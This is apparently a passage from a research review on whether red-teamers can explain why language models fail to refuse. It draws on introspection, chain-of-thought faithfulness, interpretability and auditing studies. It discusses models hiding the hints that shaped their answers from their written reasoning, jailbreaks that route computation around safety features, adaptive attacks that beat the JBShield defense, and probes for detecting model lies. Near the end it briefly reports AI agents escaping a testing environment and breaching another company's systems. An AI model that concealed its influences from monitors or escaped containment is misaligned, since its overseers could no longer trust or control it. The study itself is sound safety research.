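| **Report on an internal state** | While experimenters control that state | It changes when they change the state, and seldom appears when they leave the state alone |

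### Explanations after the fact

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum. Its reply gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. An AI investigator proposed that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with those names, but in only 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

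The second number supports the explanation, and would support it equally well if Gemma had proposed it. But models are poor at proposing such tests. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models can't reliably describe circumstances in which they would have acted differently.

Training can improve models' predictions of their own behavior, though not in a way that suggests self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior, and the models improved substantially. They then tested for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same data lacks. After they trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Free-form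 explanations from models trained to write them helped weaker models predict the behavior but misled stronger ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test of privileged access. They tested twelve model configurations from six labs on nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to pushback. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user objects. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then calculated the Pearson correlation r between predicted and measured rates.

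A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means that they don't track it at all. The score measures how well a model predicts where it is more likely to fail, but not how accurately it predicts its failure rate. If a model gives in 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three subjects and predicts 0%, 10% and 20%, r is 1 although every prediction is 10 points too low.

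| Source of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| **The model about itself, from a description of the situation** | +0.04 |
| **The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions** | +0.24 |
| **The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions** | +0.28 |
| **Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions** | +0.35 |
| **Other models' measured behavior, averaged** | +0.53 |

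Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself, and the small difference could be due to chance. The gap between +0.35 and +0.24 looks more damaging than it is, because the +0.35 averages many forecasts, which cancels some of their errors, while the +0.24 comes from one forecaster at a time. Comparing each model's answers with its own behavior and with other models' behavior avoids this problem. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with that of the others, a difference of only 0.02.

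A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in a test of academic ability was specific to individual models, compared with about 97% in tests of whether agents follow policies. The policy tests left much more room for self-knowledge, but the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, which made the behavior hard for anyone to predict. On two of the nine evaluations, the models' answers added some information beyond the average behavior of other models. This could reflect some self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

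When the question named the model itself as the subject, models that had seen only a description gave clearly lower estimates on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. They put their own rates about 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general.

A red-teamer's question differs from these because the model can see a record of the failure. The closest condition in the study gave models their own measured results from other parts of an evaluation. They reached +0.19, while a separate Claude model given the same records reached +0.28. The useful information was in the records, and the models that had produced them were no better at interpreting them.

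*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) provides at most weak evidence to the contrary. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received it in a fresh conversation. Their predictions were right 80.0% to 95.7% of the time. Many of the requests were clearly safe or clearly harmful, so general knowledge of what assistants refuse might be enough to achieve this accuracy. Gondil did not test how well one model could predict another's refusals. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 78.8%. Much of that fall is unavoidable, because if a model refuses a request 30% of the time, the best fixed prediction, that it will not refuse, is right only 70% of the time.

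### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning text is more plausible as evidence than an explanation written after the answer, because the model generates it first and can use it to produce the answer. But the model may also reach the answer for other reasons and generate text that only justifies it.

To test whether a model accurately explains its answers, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise describes models that acknowledged planted hints in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

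Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on hard science questions that each could usually answer correctly. A simple hint put a wrong answer in the text surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. The researchers measured

rate of following the hint without mentioning it − rate of choosing the same option with no hint

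For simple hints, the result ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints, but its output nearly always mentioned that it had done so.

The results support a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between reasoning as rationalization and reasoning as computation. If a model needs written steps to reach an answer, those steps will appear in the text, but otherwise the text may leave out the real cause of the answer. Dhoot and colleagues add that they can't tell from their experiment whether a model that ignored a complex hint was unable to work it out or was less likely to follow it once it had to write out its reasoning. They also found that models often wrote out their use of a hint when they could have worked it out silently, a tendency that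 further training might remove.

Red-teamers propose causes such as a loss of attention to the request, or a harm signal that no longer leads to refusal. These would arise in the computation behind each token and would not need written steps. Reasoning text could therefore reveal a multi-step plan while leaving out the cause of a failed refusal.

How an influence reaches a model also affects whether the model mentions it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a cue about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and looked for answers that matched it. The cue appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among answers that matched the cue, all 15 models less often stated that they had decided to tailor the answer when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage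 points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

Some of these answers may have matched the cue by chance, since each question had only two predefined sides. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had not committed to a side when asked without a cue. They also point out that when a model says it decided to use a cue, this does not prove that the cue caused its answer.

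The kind of hint can matter even more. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A red-teamer who checked only harmful hints would have judged the model's reasoning text highly reliable.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. A tester with only chat access often can't do this and may not see the actual reasoning. In AISI's replays, some apparent refusals seem to have come from a separate model that summarized the reasoning.

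### Reports about a state that experimenters set

When a model reports on itself, nobody ordinarily knows its true internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore set the state directly. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

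A reply counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and also identified the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push toward agreement does not explain the result. Because the reports changed with the model's internal state, the result is evidence that models' statements about themselves are sometimes more than generic talk.

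Later studies repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also compared a model before and after chat training, and with its refusal direction removed. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asked models that can process images to distinguish an injected concept from something they had seen.

| Model and study | Noticed the injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
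|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.1**, Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| **Gemma 3 27B**, *Did I See It or Think It?* | – | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| **Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection**, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| **The same, with refusal removed** | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| **Gemma 3 27B before chat training** | 39.5% to 41.7% | – | 42.3% |

Before chat training, Gemma reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one, so its reports carried no information. After training, a "yes" was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was still weak evidence against one. Gemma missed 89.2% of the weaker injections, so someone who thought an injection 50% likely beforehand should still think it 47% likely after a "no". Removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate almost sixfold, which suggests that training the model to refuse also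 trained it to deny having noticed anything.

Models also notice a disturbance more easily than they can name it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, a small Qwen model reported noticing 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can often tell that something is unusual without knowing what, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection and naming to largely different parts of the network. A red-teamer who asks a model which weakness a prompt exploited relies on the model's ability to name a disturbance, which is less reliable than its ability to notice one.

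The model's reports are less reliable when the question does not mention injections. In most of these experiments, the prompt told the model that an injection was possible. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies given under injection suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept.

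One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains its output after the fact. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply, and the model called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its earlier behavior therefore depended on earlier activations and not only on the transcript. An account that draws on earlier activations can still be false, since the model had never chosen the word.

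### A model that says it was "overloaded by context"

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request that follows thirty pages of other text. When the tester asks why, the model replies that it was "overloaded by context". Like "attention saturation", this phrase could mean several things, so the tester first has to choose a meaning, such as that the earlier text drew attention away from the request.

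The model's explanation would be just as natural if the failure had another cause. The thirty pages might contain examples of compliance that the model imitated, or assign a role that stopped it from acting on the harm it recognized. The service might have dropped the start of the conversation, including the operator's safety instructions. The model might even have complied without the thirty pages. In each case, the conversation contains a long prompt and a reply that the tester calls a failure, and overload is an obvious explanation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from text about them, and such text may well include the idea that long contexts overwhelm a model.

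Several tests could distinguish these possibilities.

| Test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| **Send the request without the thirty pages** | The model refuses |
| **Replace the pages with neutral text of the same length** | The model still complies |
| **With access to the weights, restore attention to the request and leave the text unchanged** | The model refuses again |
| **Ask for an explanation of long-prompt failures that have a known, different cause** | The model seldom mentions overload |
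| **Insert a compliant reply that the model never wrote, and ask why it complied** | The model does not blame overload |
| **Have another model explain the same transcript** | Its explanation predicts the effects of prompt edits less well |

Removing the pages, replacing them and restoring attention all test whether overload caused the failure, and would work equally well if the model had given no explanation. The other tests check whether the model's explanations are reliable. A model could fail all of them and still happen to be right about the overload.

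The value of a model's explanation for a failure depends on how much more often the model gives it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a model gives loss of attention as the explanation for 60% of the long-prompt failures that loss of attention caused, and for 55% of those with other causes. A tester who began with even odds that loss of attention caused a failure should be 52% confident after reading that explanation.

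## What internal measurements and interventions leave unsettled

Restoring a model's attention to a harmful request would test the overload explanation more directly than any prompt could. But experiments inside a model can mislead in some of the same ways as experiments on prompts. Editing an activation may change several things at once, and two explanations may predict the same result.

### Four findings about a part of a network

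A researcher who says that part of a network is "responsible" for refusal may have shown any of four things.

| Finding | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodability** | Trains a probe on the part's activations | The part carries information about harm or refusal |
| **Sufficiency** | Changes the part where the model would normally comply | The change can produce a refusal |
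| **Necessity** | Removes the part where the model would normally refuse | Those refusals depend on the part |
| **Specificity** | Makes random changes of the same size, and tests unrelated tasks | The effect belongs to this part and is not general damage |

A hypothetical model with four internal parts, A, B, C and D, shows how measurements and interventions can give different results. The model refuses when C and at least one of A and B are active. A, B and D respond only to harmful requests, but no later part of the model uses D. C responds to every request, and the model cannot write a sensible reply without it.

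| | Does it reveal harm? | Does switching it on make the model refuse a harmless request? | Does switching it off end the refusal of a harmful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | No, because B still works |
| **C** | No | No, because it is already on | Yes, but replies to harmless requests turn into nonsense |
| **D** | Yes | No | No |

Switching off parts A and B together stops the model from refusing but leaves its other replies intact. A researcher who switched off one part at a time would miss this and might conclude that the model doesn't use its harm signal to refuse.

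Decodability is the easiest of the four to find, and a probe can find it even in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. A probe on the model's activations still had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the words. A harm probe should therefore have to beat the same probe on randomized copies of the network, not just chance. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the conventional 0.05 level,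 since the smallest p-value they allow is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Tests of sufficiency can go wrong when an edit pushes activations outside their normal range. If activations along some direction usually lie between −2 and 3, and a researcher pushes them to 20, later layers receive inputs that never occurred in training. A refusal produced this way may have little to do with how the network ordinarily refuses. The same doubt applies where Chowdhury and colleagues' repairs added more than the roleplay prompt had removed. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that even a modest edit can activate a dormant pathway, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

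If removing part of a network doesn't stop refusal, the part may still have contributed to it, because other parts can compensate for the loss. Researchers call this the "hydra effect", and it probably occurred in Coalson and Hong's retrained Llama. Even when removal stops refusal, the part may support much more than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the averaged refusal direction was necessary for refusal but not fully specific to it.

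*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful edit shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks. A third kind of claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt if a given activation had been different. Researchers with the weights can check this by rerunning the same prompt with the edit, as LOCA does, whereas doctors can't give the same patient two treatments at the same moment. The result holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a theory of how the prompts are related.

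### Removing the suspicious features

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for the internal causes of jailbreaks in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack, and drew a graph of the model's computation for each prompt. The nodes were features that a separate network had learned to detect, and the edges estimated how strongly one feature influenced another. They compared the two graphs in each pair to see which features appeared only under attack and how much the strongest paths through the network changed.

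Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Success correlated with how much the strongest paths changed (r = 0.46, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.72), but not significantly with the number of features an attack suppressed or added. Wagle and colleagues infer that jailbreaks route the computation around a model's safety features instead of switching them off.

They then tested whether the new features caused the successes. In each successful attack, they set the three that had activated most strongly to zero. The model did not refuse in any of the four cases.

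The researchers suggest three explanations, which could all be true. They chose features by how active they were, and an active feature may have little influence on the output. The attack may have spread its effect across many features that can substitute for one another. The graph may also not capture the real causal structure.

The researchers favor the second explanation, but it fits at least one attack poorly. That attack's graph contained only three new features, so they had removed all of them. Any backup must have been somewhere else, perhaps in later layers, since the graphs cover at most the first ten of the model's 32. LOCA makes the first explanation look stronger, because it chooses changes by their estimated effect and needed only a few to restore refusals.

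Four failures are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with an intervention that works up to 60% of the time. The researchers' measure of success was crude too, since they had the model generate only ten tokens and checked those for refusal language. One of the "successful" attacks produced a reply beginning "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal, although they report that it went on to technical content. These results contradict the abstract's claim that targeted interventions improve the model's robustness.

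Wagle and colleagues also ran the analysis on a larger sample of 500 pairs in which the harmless request and the attack had unrelated topics. The path measure was exactly zero for every pair because the two graphs shared no paths to compare, so the correlation still rests on the original four successes.

Internal signals that accompany known jailbreaks can also make an unreliable defense. JBShield flags a prompt when two internal signals, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks, are both strong, and its designers reported that in some settings no attacks got through. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the defense on Llama 3 8B and found that attacks adapted to it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. The pair of signals could be detected in the jailbreaks that JBShield's designers had studied, but it was not necessary for the model to fail.

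### Many explanations of one network

An internal experiment can succeed without settling the explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so we might expect that looking inside a network would show which one it uses.

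One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons in each as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry out their steps. To test a place, they copied its activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

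The totals depend partly on the counting method, since circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But the two algorithms do have different steps, and a demanding causal test could not distinguish between them.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but think that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should show why.

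Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that the copying test can become meaningless. The test relies on a map that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. They proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. Those models cannot do the task, so the match must have come from the map.

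Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps. The refusal direction is linear, so the theorem doesn't undermine it. But a researcher who looks only for linear structure is assuming that the model stores the relevant information linearly.

Some researchers reply that explanations don't have to be unique. When Makelov and colleagues raised the problem of dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues answered in 2024 that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. A developer who wants a working monitor could reasonably accept this, but a red-teamer can't accept it while saying that a model failed through role assimilation and not attention saturation, because the red-teamer is claiming that one explanation is right and a rival is wrong.

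*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook but asks researchers to report every explanation their evidence allows, not just the one their method returned. Choosing the simplest explanation won't always settle which is right, because many of the smallest circuits for XOR also conflict with each other. More varied interventions are more promising. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

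It may also be a mistake to judge an explanation as simply right or wrong. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the usual formal standard gives only a yes or a no, which makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. Most accounts of refusal are probably partial. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

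The more modest claims about components still hold. Experiments show that removing a certain direction stops a certain Llama model from refusing, and this remains true whichever algorithm best describes the model.

### From an open model to a closed one

Red-teamers usually want to explain failures in commercial models, while most of the internal evidence comes from smaller open ones. For a mechanism found in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to explain a failure in a frontier model, one of the most capable available, at least four things have to be true:

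1. The frontier model fails in response to the same features of the prompt, in the same combinations.
2. It has internal signals that correspond to Llama's and play the same part in refusal.
3. The prompt changes those signals in the same way.
4. Nothing else in the product, such as a router or a hidden instruction, explains the failure better.

If we think each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, the explanation has about a 41% chance of being correct.

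An outside tester can check whether the open-model account applies to a commercial model, for example by running Chowdhury and colleagues' eight combinations on it. In the open models, the persona had a much larger effect when the scenario was already present. If the persona had just as large an effect without the scenario in the commercial model, that would be evidence against the account. If the commercial model showed the same pattern as the open ones, that would give the account some support, although other mechanisms might produce the pattern too.

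The evidence that open models share internal signals is reasonably good, since both the refusal direction and the pattern that Chowdhury and colleagues measured recurred across models. There is less evidence for closed models. Lindsey's experiments on Claude show that adding vectors works in at least one commercial model, but those vectors represented ordinary words rather than refusal.

Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then worked on the commercial ones without further access. The open and commercial models must share some weakness, but the same text could exploit it through different internal mechanisms in each model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also several generations old.

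Frontier models now do much of their work over long stretches of reasoning and action. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single token, and behavior over many tokens remains hard to analyze. Even a complete account of how a small model begins a refusal would not explain most of a long run, such as one of AISI's replays of Mythos 5.

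### Between a chat window and the weights

A developer can give outsiders more than a chat window without handing over its model.

| What the tester gets | What it adds to the study of a failure |
|---|---|
| **Token probabilities** | How close the model came to replying differently |
| **Fine-tuning** | Whether the model has an ability that it normally refuses to use |
| **Probes and edits that the developer runs** | Whether a mechanism from an open model is present in this one |
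| **Training data and internal documents** | Where in development the weakness may have arisen |

Suppose a prompt makes compliance a hundred times as likely, raising its chance from 0.01% to 1%. A tester who draws 25 replies still has a 78% chance of seeing only refusals. With token probabilities, the tester could see the shift in the opening words after one query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's tendencies without relying on samples. However, an opening word can be a poor guide to the rest of a reply, and probabilities can leak details of the model, such as the hidden dimension that Carlini and colleagues recovered.

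Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model complies with harmful requests after this, it probably had the harmful knowledge already. But its compliance is weak evidence about why a particular jailbreak worked on the original model, because the retrained model may refuse for different reasons or not refuse at all.

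Developer-run tests would be the most useful for questions about mechanism. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write their tests on a mock version of a model, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. Without seeing the weights, a red-teamer could use this to measure the harm signal at the request and at the start of the reply, both with and without a role.

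The developer would have to report the results honestly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes returned a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They used 1,500 small classifiers and trained a checker to spot the substitutions. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, the checker's AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. The figures don't carry over to language models, because these classifiers take only five numbers as input. But they illustrate why a consistent set of internal readings is harder to fake than a single answer.

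### Whether auditors need to look inside

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box access, along with documents and data about how the developer built the system. Without this access, testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and their results give the developer little guidance on how to fix the model beyond training on the failures they found. With the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and trace them to particular components. Casper and colleagues also worry that a weak audit may do harm by giving the public false confidence.

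One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Black-box testers can look for replies that flatter a user's politics, but they can't be sure they have found them all. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its replies. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to establish that no classifier could do this, because one kind can miss what another finds, as happened in Nayan and colleagues' study.

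Developers mainly object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues think this risk is manageable through restricted interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface both secure and flexible enough, since some internal readings could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

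*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more favorable case for black-box testing, because it is faithful to real behavior and the same test works on any system, whatever is inside it. The paper calls black-box access the minimum that an audit requires. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that such access is not enough, and for explaining failures both seem right. An internal study of a model without its filters could describe the model correctly and still be wrong about how the product behaves.

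Access to more layers can also add little. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the layer nearest the output to text and token probabilities raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without it. This comparison may exaggerate the layer's advantage, because the text-only auditor was given a compressed count of the words instead of full sentences.

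The gain from full access also differed by model. It was 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, and deeper layers kept helping only for Mistral. A rule about how much access auditors need could therefore be wrong for one model if it was based on another.

With full access and all the data, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. Probes on Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on lies in which pressure related to harm makes a model change its answer. In the training examples, a system prompt had told the models to lie, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect traces of that instruction. An auditor who saw only the 0.99 would have been confident that the probes had found the model's representation of lying.

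For now, developers largely decide how much auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access through an API, and that access to internals remains highly limited. Goyal and colleagues describe how OpenAI handled outside review after its autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not run the kind of replay that AISI used to find out why Mythos 5 attacked.
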